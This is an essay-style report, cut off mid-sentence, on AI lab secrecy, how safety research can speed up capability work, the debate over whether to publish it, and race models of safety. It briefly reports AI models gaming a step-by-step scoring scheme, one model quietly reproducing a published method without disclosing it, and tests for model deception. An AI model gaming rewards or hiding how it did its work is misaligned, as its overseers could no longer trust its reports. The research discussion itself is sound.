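A company can release a model's weights and still be secretive about its research. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their main models, but their average score was only 30 because they withheld much of the information about how they had made them.

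Counts of scientific papers make AI companies look even more secretive. In July 2026, John Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint about private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. More than half of these companies had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, according to a news report reproduced by the blog Roughly Daily. Together, the companies accounted for one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

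That figure is a poor measure of how much frontier labs disclose. It leaves out Google, as well as the blog posts and technical reports where OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their work. Many of these billion-dollar companies probably build products on other developers' models and have little research to report.

The omissions are large. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large public database of research, and had to collect them from the company's website. They also found that Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI had more citations than those of the top four universities in their sample combined. The preprint is better evidence that most valuable AI start-ups do not take part in open science than that the leading labs have stopped doing so.

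### Do labs hold back less about safety?

Labs probably publish a larger share of their safety findings than of their capability findings, but nobody has measured this directly. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. That is about 15 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities' (or 18 and 13 per cent if the overall totals already include the safety papers).

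Companies therefore devote at least as large a share of their published work to safety as universities do. But outsiders cannot tell from this how much safety work companies keep to themselves, because they cannot count unpublished findings. Suppose a lab publishes 60 safety papers and 340 others, so that 15 per cent of its papers are about safety. If it made 100 safety findings and 1,000 others, it published 60 per cent of its safety findings and 34 per cent of the rest. If it made 300 safety findings and the same 1,000 others, it published only 20 per cent of its safety findings and was more secretive about safety than about its other work.

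Strauss and colleagues' definition is also broad. It includes work that makes models more reliable, and therefore easier to sell. Companies have a commercial reason to do this work, and sometimes to keep it secret.

The transparency index gives more direct evidence that labs treat the two kinds of research differently. Companies usually publish the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, even when they disclose little about training. But Wan and colleagues found that the companies often described their tests too briefly for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the questions in training may do well without the ability, or the good behaviour, the test is meant to measure.

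A lab's method is often more useful to other safety researchers than its result. If a lab reports that its model attempted deception in 2 per cent of trials, an outside group learns something about that model. If the lab also publishes the trials and the scoring rules, the group can test other models and look for forms of deception that the lab missed.

Labs disclose least about what happens after release. Only 4 per cent of the company papers that Strauss and colleagues studied covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of models in medicine and finance. The share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent, perhaps partly because they lack the data. Only the companies have full records of what users ask, how the models reply and which safeguards fail. When they let academics see such data, they often require their approval before publication.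 This fits the incentives described earlier, which make a lab more willing to share a safety method than evidence of its own failures.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over outside reviewers' reports on their models, according to two people who knew about the talks (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies had said in September that reviewers should be free to publish their main findings, but they feared that the reports could expose trade secrets.

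The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that reviewers are free to tell readers if the cuts were large.

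A lab can have good reasons to cut parts of a reviewer's report. To explain why a safeguard fails, the reviewer may have to describe how the lab trained the model, which is a capability secret. But readers of the edited report cannot tell whether the lab removed a training method or an embarrassing result. Even a lab that wants to be open about safety will withhold some safety findings if it cannot publish them without revealing capability secrets.

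### How long do AI secrets last?

AI secrets seem to last for months rather than years. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper explaining its method.

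The four months between the releases are only a rough measure of how long the secret lasted. OpenAI had the method before it released the preview, so its lead was longer than four months. DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar, which would have left it little of OpenAI's secret to discover. Once o1 was public, every competitor also knew that this kind of training worked, and that alone could save a lab months of work on other approaches.

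The gap between closed and open-weight models is another rough measure of how long secrets last. In late 2026, the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best closed models. Their developers may have lagged because they had fewer chips, not because they lacked ideas. They may also have matched earlier closed models by using quite different methods. The gap shows how long a lab keeps its lead in capabilities, but a particular training secret could last longer or shorter than that.

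Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. In distillation, a rival sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Collecting the answers can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text), a million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. The rival still has to pay for training, but it gets examples of good work that might have taken experts years to write.

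OpenAI and Anthropic say Chinese developers have distilled American models in this way. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this helped, because the developers also do their own research.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. They can also close suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But they cannot sell a model's answers without letting customers see them. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, mostly helps a developer that is behind, because it cannot begin until the stronger model is available and does not show how to build the next one. A lab that uses a new model privately for six months before releasing it delays any distillation of that model by six months.

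Employees who change jobs also carry secrets between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Employees may not take confidential documents with them, but they will probably remember which experiments failed. The labs evidently think this knowledge is valuable. According to Stan, they worried that reviewers working inside one lab could take its secrets to another, and the proposals under discussion included a ban on working at two labs at once.

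### What closed labs lose by working apart

If rivals learn most secrets within a year, secretive companies lose much less from not sharing than they would if each had to work alone. Advocates of openness usually assume that each does.

Suppose three labs each make ten useful findings a month, with no duplicates. If they share everything immediately, each can use 1,080 findings after three years. If nothing leaks, each has only its own 360, or a third of the total. If every finding reaches the other labs after a year, roughly the delay that Mansfield found for new products, each lab has 840, or 78 per cent. If the delay is four months, each has 1,000, or 93 per cent.

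The faster AI research advances, the more a closed lab loses by hearing about its rivals' work late. If the total number of findings doubles every year, half of them are always less than a year old. A lab then has 67 per cent of all findings if it learns of its rivals' work a year late, and 86 per cent if it learns of it four months late.

These figures leave out wasted effort. Separate labs repeat one another's experiments, including the failed ones, and a leak saves a lab no work if it arrives after the lab has made the same discovery. Some know-how may also never leak. But rivals probably try hardest to learn the most important secrets, so a lab that misses a fifth of the findings may miss much less than a fifth of their value.

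In the example, keeping a secret for four months slows the labs as a group only a little, but it could let the leader finish first. A lab can therefore have a strong reason to keep a secret that it knows will not last.

The same delay can be dangerous when the secret is a safety method. If one lab learns to prevent a serious fault and the others find out four months later, they may release several models with the fault in the meantime.

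Leaks help rival labs more than they help researchers outside the companies. Rival labs can hire engineers who know secret methods, and they have the computing power to act on rumours. University safety groups can seldom do either. They can train their own models on the answers of a company's model, but those answers won't include the company's incident reports or its records of how millions of people use the model. Frontier labs' secrecy may therefore be more effective at keeping safety evidence from outside researchers than at keeping training methods from competitors.

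## Who gains when safety findings are published?

How much a frontier lab's capability research gains from open safety work depends on the leakage share, L. The earlier examples used invented numbers for L, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI. The evidence consists of a few case histories, some studies of what safety tests measure, and a long debate among safety researchers about whether to publish at all.

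### Three safety ideas that capability researchers used

The best-known case is learning from human feedback. It is hard to write a formula for good behaviour, so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train AI systems without one. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the system to do whatever the second model rated highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

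OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022, it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used almost the same method, and its success drew a lot of money into AI.

This safety finding helped capability research mainly through OpenAI's own work, not through publication. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop the method, and the company built a product with it. Keeping their papers secret would have slowed OpenAI's rivals but not OpenAI.

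The labs would probably have found something similar anyway. Researchers had been training simpler systems on people's judgements since at least 2008. Developers can also train a model to imitate good answers that people have written, which has much of the same effect. A reasonable guess is that the safety work brought useful chatbots forward by months rather than years. Labs still train models on people's preferences, and they also use newer methods that reward answers a computer can check.

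Feedback on each step of reasoning has a similar history. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, it may learn to reach them by reasoning that people cannot follow or would not approve of. Some safety researchers proposed rewarding each sound step instead. For OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A model trained on these labels then picked from many attempted solutions to each new problem, and its pick was correct 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final answers. OpenAI described the method as good for safety and published the labels.

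*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites this kind of work as an example of capability research labelled as safety. "Scalable oversight" originally meant supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge, but the paper found that researchers increasingly used the term for giving step-by-step feedback and raising mathematics scores.

The method mattered less than it first seemed to. DeepSeek tried it while developing R1 and gave up, reporting in 2025 that steps were hard to define and check, and that models learned to exploit the scoring. R1 learned mainly from whether its final answers were right. Developers have since returned to grading the reasoning itself for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. They probably didn't need safety researchers to give them this idea, since mathematics teachers have long given marks for working.

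The third case comes from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Other researchers were then looking for designs that could handle long texts with less computation than the transformer, but their designs were bad at this kind of recall. The finding gave them a simple test for it, and the designers of H3, Hyena and Mamba, three of the new architectures, all drew on tests of this kind. Mamba passed such a test on sequences of a million tokens after training on sequences of only 256.

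Companies such as AI21 Labs and Nvidia have released models that combine Mamba layers with transformer layers. Frontier labs mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those labs benefited too. The interpretability work probably saved designers only weeks or months, because it gave them a way to diagnose a weakness but not a new design, and similar tests of recall already existed.

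People remember these cases because the findings leaked, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety findings leak. The guesses about what labs would have found anyway are also weak evidence, since most discoveries look inevitable afterwards.

### Do safety tests measure capability?

Ren and colleagues took a more systematic approach. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the single dimension that explained the most variation in the scores (about 71 per cent). They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

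| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| TAP | It resists attempts by another AI to get harmful answers | −43% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
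| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. For comparison, the average correlation between one capability test and another was 68 per cent.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model gives every answer with the same confidence, its score on a set of right-or-wrong questions is

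(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives each answer 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but gives each answer 85 per cent confidence is less well calibrated, yet its score is 0.06, which is much better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 96 per cent between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation was only 20 per cent when they used a measure that leaves out the second part of the formula.

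These figures show that more capable models tend to score better on some safety tests, so they measure how capability benefits safety. The leakage share, L, concerns how safety research benefits capability, and the figures are only indirectly related to it. If a new method improves a model's TruthfulQA score, the most likely reason is that the model now knows more or reasons better, and a capability researcher could use the method. But a low or negative correlation does not rule out leakage. A method that stops models from flattering users might also make them more useful at work, and a lab would then adopt it to win customers.

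The results are a better guide to choosing research topics. If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, the labs will reduce it without help, and research on it is likely to produce findings that they can use to improve capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on the many problems that remain or get worse as models grow. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores.

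Later studies make it harder to give one figure for a whole field. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). Tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A lab could raise that score by making its model better at reasoning and report the result as progress on bias.

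*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges which were unsafe. Across 20 models, the headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so a small sample could have led to the opposite conclusion. The headline score is also flawed because a model that calls every record unsafe scores higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

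Citations could provide more direct evidence, as they did for genes and mice. Researchers could count how often capability papers cite safety papers, and check whether they use the findings or only mention them. The closest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), looks instead at links between safety and AI ethics research. It analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that researchers in the two fields mostly work within their own groups, with 5 per cent of the papers accounting for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. If links from safety to capability research are as concentrated, a few safety papers provide most of the help to capability research and the rest provide almost none.

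Experiments could also help. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks, for instance, how often methods that reduce models' false statements also improve abilities that a scheming model could use. Nobody seems to have answered that yet.

### What AI models learn from published methods

Developers now train AI models on much of what researchers publish, which could make it easier for labs to absorb outside findings. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, provides some early evidence.

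Researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours on AI chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

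Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper. They did better but still fell short of the original result. Astra rebuilt part of the published method without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, got poor results and abandoned it.

The comparison cannot show whether the newer models did better because they knew the method or because they were more capable in general. A fairer test gives the same model the task with and without the paper. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text, it also failed to match the original, which suggests that even an AI researcher that knows a method may struggle to make it work. Because the method was a capability finding, the study is evidence about how easily a lab could use a published idea, not about how many safety ideas are worth using.

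### Should safety researchers publish?

In a 2024 forum post, *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake argued that it is very hard to tell in advance which ideas will do more good than harm. Leake also argued that building a safe superhuman AI is probably harder than building an unsafe one, and that far more people and money go into capability than into safety. Leake concluded that safety researchers should share their ideas only in private, with other safety researchers they trust.

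The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had already tried something close to this. In 2018 it announced that it would keep new results to itself unless it specifically decided to release them. It feared that a deeper understanding of how to build controllable AI would also help people build powerful AI. It also expected its researchers to think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to publish. In 2020, MIRI said this research had gone more slowly than it had hoped and it was looking for a new approach. Outsiders cannot judge how much secrecy slowed the research, because they have seen little of it.

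Defenders of publishing mostly reply that safety research is too small a field to speed up capability research much. Safety papers make up at most 2 per cent of AI publications, according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). Suppose that 1,000 people do capability research and 100 equally able people do safety research, and that a fifth of the safety findings also help capability. Publishing them gives capability research the equivalent of 20 more people, or 2 per cent. A dangerous system that would otherwise become possible in 24 months would then be possible about two weeks sooner.

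Suppose the safety researchers need 20 months if they publish, and secrecy would cut their pace by 20 per cent, the low end of Williams's estimate for restrictions on genes. With secrecy they would need 25 months and would finish a month after the dangerous system becomes possible. If they publish, they finish more than three months before it does.

Leake's side can answer that a rare finding can matter far more than the average one. In this example, a single finding that brought the dangerous system forward by six months would make publishing everything the worse choice. The researchers could withhold that finding and publish the rest, but only if they recognised it. Few people who watched a simulated robot do a backflip in 2017 probably foresaw that the method used to train it would help produce ChatGPT.

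Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well at the time, and that as human feedback became more valuable, somebody was more certain to use it. He also argued that safety researchers needed a simple working method before they could study its failures and develop better ones. He added that holding back such methods might only delay progress for a while, and that people would underestimate AI in the meantime and then face a more sudden change.

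Christiano's argument about substitutes is persuasive, though he had an obvious interest in the conclusion. The argument about sudden change is more doubtful because it assumes that labs would later make up the lost progress quickly and that safety researchers would not use the extra time well.

Another common reply is that safety researchers rarely have ideas that capability researchers lack. The labs employ many excellent people who work on capability full-time, and it would be surprising if safety researchers kept finding improvements before them by accident. Even reasonably good ideas from safety researchers can speed up capability, as critics of publishing point out, but the labs are likely to find such ideas themselves. The objection to publishing is strongest for ideas that come from looking at models in an unusual way, as interpretability researchers do.

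In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan worried that a better understanding of how models work would suggest ways to improve them. They concluded that no single rule fits all the work. They recommended that researchers widely publish findings that are of little use for improving capabilities, and first show those that are more useful for this to a few trusted people.

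Some researchers would publish a finding if its ratio of safety progress to capability progress is higher than the average for AI research. This rule can mislead a group whose other work is very good for safety. Suppose the rest of the field produces ten units of safety progress and 100 of capability, and the group adds ten of safety and none of capability. The overall ratio is then 20 to 100, or 0.2. A new finding worth one unit of safety and eight of capability has a ratio of 0.125, which is better than the rest of the field's 0.1. But publishing it would lower the overall ratio to 21 to 108, or about 0.19. The group should compare the finding's ratio with the overall ratio, which includes its own work.

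A finding can also do harm without helping capability. If researchers publish a method that solves part of the safety problem, a lab may treat it as a full solution and release a system it would otherwise have held back. The researchers can describe the method's limits, but a lab that doesn't believe in the remaining problem may ignore those limits. This is a serious worry only if the lab would have waited without the method, because a lab that intends to go ahead regardless is safer with a partial solution than with none.

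### What decides who gains

Bostrom gives one argument that openness favours safety and another that it favours capability. The second, mentioned earlier, is that safety work has less to gain because it is already fairly open. Suppose safety researchers publish 80 per cent of their findings and capability researchers publish 40 per cent. If everyone starts publishing everything, published safety findings increase by 25 per cent and published capability findings by 150 per cent.

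The other argument is that outsiders are more useful for correcting mistakes about safety than mistakes about capabilities. A developer that overestimates what its system can do soon finds out when the system fails, but one that overestimates its system's safety may get no such warning, so wishful thinking can last longer. Bostrom adds that outsiders may care more about the public good than the developer's own staff do, and so may put more effort into safety. He notes that the reverse would be true of an unusually altruistic group, but that most groups will believe they are unusually altruistic.

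The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different policies. The argument about supply counts against a general rule that all AI researchers should publish everything, but not against safety researchers publishing safety findings. The argument about mistakes supports letting outsiders examine models and safety claims, which a lab can do without publishing its training methods.

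*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge a particular finding, by asking whether publishing it helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The paper suggests that much the same reasoning applies to careless users, so the test can also be applied to a lab that uses a safety finding to build more powerful systems without enough care.

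The harm from publishing a safety finding depends on whether people who might misuse it would have found it anyway, can understand and apply it, and can turn defensive knowledge to other uses. The protective benefit depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can spread.

Publishing a software flaw usually does more good than harm, because a programmer can often fix it within weeks and automatic updates carry the fix to users. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often more like the lock case, because it exploits habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing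 would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

Safety findings about a model itself often resemble reports of software flaws. If someone publishes a way to make a model's safeguards fail, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter for all users at once. This works only while the developer controls the model's weights.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. Frontier labs are often above this zone and small start-ups below it, so the developers who gain the most capability from a safety paper are probably those some way behind the leaders. They may also gain the most safety, since they are less likely to have found the safety method themselves.

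They reject the popular excuse for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons like that, the whole field publishes everything. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want everyone to follow. Their objection counts against a safety researcher who publishes a risky finding only because another is about to. It does not affect the argument that labs would have discovered human feedback by themselves, because then the labs would have had it whatever safety researchers did.

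### Which safety work leaks most

These considerations suggest a rough order:

| Kind of safety work | Likely leakage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to do what people want | High | Customers want the same thing |
| Supervising work that people cannot easily judge | High | Better feedback also trains better models |
| Interpretability | Usually low, occasionally high | Most findings describe a model, but a few suggest how to improve one |
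| Tests for dangerous abilities | Low to medium | A lab can train a model to do well on a public test |
| Monitoring models and blocking misuse | Low | It limits what a model does |
| Evidence that a model deceives or disobeys | Low | It reveals a problem without improving the model |

The order concerns what labs gain, but attackers may gain from different work. For example, a published filter for AI-written text lets a propagandist discard whatever it catches and use the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the makers of Grover, a system that wrote fake news articles, filtered its output this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Monitoring research can therefore be risky to publish in full even if its leakage share is low.

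An open group's leakage share, L, depends heavily on its mix of work. Suppose that 80 per cent of findings about training and supervision help capability, and 5 per cent of all other safety findings do. If a group publishes 20 findings about training and supervision and 80 others, L is 0.2. If it publishes 50 of each, L is about 0.43. These percentages are guesses, but they make an L of 0.1 to 0.4 seem plausible for safety research as a whole. That range is below the limit of 0.6 in the earlier example with a company of 40.

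As in the earlier examples, a simple count could understate or overstate how much a lab gains. One finding as useful as training on human feedback may be worth more to a lab than the other 99 together, and a very large lab may save little time even if L is high.

Safety researchers could replace some of this guesswork with data. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method makes misuse easier, and Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly scores on each new safety test correlate with capability. If researchers also ran standard capability tests on a model before and after applying a new safety method, others could see how often such methods make models more capable.

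## How do rivals respond in a race?

The leakage share, L, measures how much a rival can learn from published work, but not how the rival reacts. A company that sees others catching up may buy more chips or skip safety tests, while one that knows it is far ahead may slow down. Economists have studied such reactions mostly in models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to succeed wins a prize.

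### Buying a chance to be first

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a firm's spending buys a rate of success, which is its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. If the firm's rate is h and all the firms' rates add up to H, the probability that it has won by year t is

(h/H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

A firm's chance of having won the race by a given time is its share of the total effort multiplied by the probability that anyone has succeeded by then. If a firm with a success rate of 0.2 a year races a rival with a rate of 0.3, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning eventually. After two years, there is a 63 per cent chance that one of them has succeeded and a 25 per cent chance that this firm has won.

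How much a firm spends depends on when it has to pay. Loury assumed that firms pay for all their research at the start, and found that each spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that firms keep paying until somebody wins. A firm's expected profit is then

(Vh − x) / (a + h + r) − F

where V is the prize, x the firm's yearly spending, a its rivals' combined rate, r the discount rate and F the cost of entering the race. With this change, more rivals make each firm try harder. A firm without rivals can afford to wait, because the prize will still be there next year.

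Suppose the prize for a discovery is $10 billion, the discount rate is 5 per cent and entry is free. Spending $100 million a year gives a firm a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, and doubling that rate takes four times the spending. A lone firm's best choice is to spend about $320 million a year, and the discovery then takes 5.6 years on average. If it has one equal rival, each firm spends $1.2 billion a year, and the average wait until one of them makes the discovery is 17 months. With four rivals, each firm spends $2 billion a year and the average wait is about five months.

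Frontier labs fall between the two models, since they pay salaries every month but commit to data centres years ahead. If Lee and Wilde's model fits them better, publications that help more companies reach the frontier will make the existing labs race harder.

Firms can also watch one another during a race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models this and finds that competitors try hardest when they are level. Suppose some extra effort multiplies a firm's odds of winning by 1.5. That effort adds ten percentage points for a firm with an even chance of winning, but only about three for a firm with a 90 per cent chance and about four for a firm with a 10 per cent chance. A publication that helps a laggard catch up can therefore make both firms spend more.

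Information about a rival's progress can discourage a follower. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a small lead is sometimes enough to make a follower give up. But if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower has a reason to keep trying, because it may overtake the leader before the leader can react. Publishing a capability result shows rivals how wide the gap is, but publishing a method can also close it.

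### What labs learn about their position

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies the danger of this knowledge, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates its model. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

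Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the next team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, which is then also the most it can expect to gain. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. The leader is secure as long as accepting defeat is at least as good, so the highest safety it can afford is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a publication halves the lead, the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

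Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that average risk can be higher when teams know one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two teams have scores k and j, the first wins with probability

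e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mj))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A team that is 0.2 ahead has a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, a 77 per cent chance if m is 6, and a 98 per cent chance if m is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety buys little advantage, so even teams that know they are close have less reason to do it.

Making capabilities public then leads teams to compete less if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. In one illustration with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that top AI labs had regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, contrary to what the earlier model would predict.

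Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented some of this. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind in space, and they hurried to catch up. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose cases that fit.

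Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, as many new AI models are. But customers can switch when a better model comes out, so a small lead may not decide much. The race is also more dangerous if the losers' systems can cause a disaster too, because each developer's own caution then protects it less.

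### Safety warnings as news of progress

Safety findings can reveal a lab's position in the race even when they describe no technical methods. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, notes that such test results often reflect a model's general ability, so competitors who read them may learn that they are behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), there is no public evidence that OpenAI sped up its work in response to the announcement. But OpenAI did report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough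 elsewhere.

Ding models a lab that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to warn the public. In a numerical example, a rival that speeds up gains 10 units if the lab is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way, it loses 6 units, including the added risk of an accident, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the lab is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Of the labs that find such dangers, 70 per cent are advanced, so if they all gave warnings, the rival would speed up after every warning.

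Advanced labs have more to lose if a rival speeds up after a warning, so they stay silent more often. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 per cent of them give a warning, compared with 28 per cent of other labs. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. The warnings still slightly reduce the overall risk of an accident, because they help people protect themselves.

In this model, if a lab's only reason to give a warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because it gives them only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. With large rewards for reporting, warnings may no longer always reduce the risk, because a lab may give one that does more harm than good to collect the reward.

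### Losing the chance to pause

A lead gives a developer time to spend on safety. Bostrom worries that openness about code and scientific findings would take this time away, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their data and computing power. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of a system is finished. If that work takes six months, a developer with a nine-month lead can do it and still release first. But if publications have cut the lead to two months, a less careful developer can overtake it while that work is under way.

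The same problem arises if safety makes a system less capable. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower speed until it found a better method, but in a close race it might lose its lead.

Openness would also increase the number of developers near the frontier, and all of them would have to be careful. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of waiting for the safety work, independently of the others. The chance that they all wait is 51 per cent with three developers and 11 per cent with ten.

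The leakage share can leave out this harm. Suppose a safety paper contains an idea that would save a follower two months of capability research, but that the leading lab already had. The leader gains nothing from the paper, so L is zero if we're measuring leakage to the leader, but its lead over the follower still shrinks by two months.

However, a lead helps only if the developer uses it to be careful. Publishing research that helps others catch up with a reckless leader may do little harm, and may do some good if the followers are more careful. Bostrom also notes that a closer race makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. People who argue for protecting the leader's head start therefore need a reason to trust the leader.

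### Why racing labs will not slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, uses illustrative numbers to estimate the pressure on labs to keep racing. It models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three.

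Slower research delays the end of the period but gives safety researchers more time to learn. Gan calls this benefit the "value of a month", meaning the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, where a reduction of 0.01 counts as 1 per cent. The value is higher when the labs are moving fast. A lab slows down until the value of a month falls to the lowest level it will accept.

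One month of delay costs a racing lab about 2.75 per cent of what it expects to earn if there is no catastrophe:

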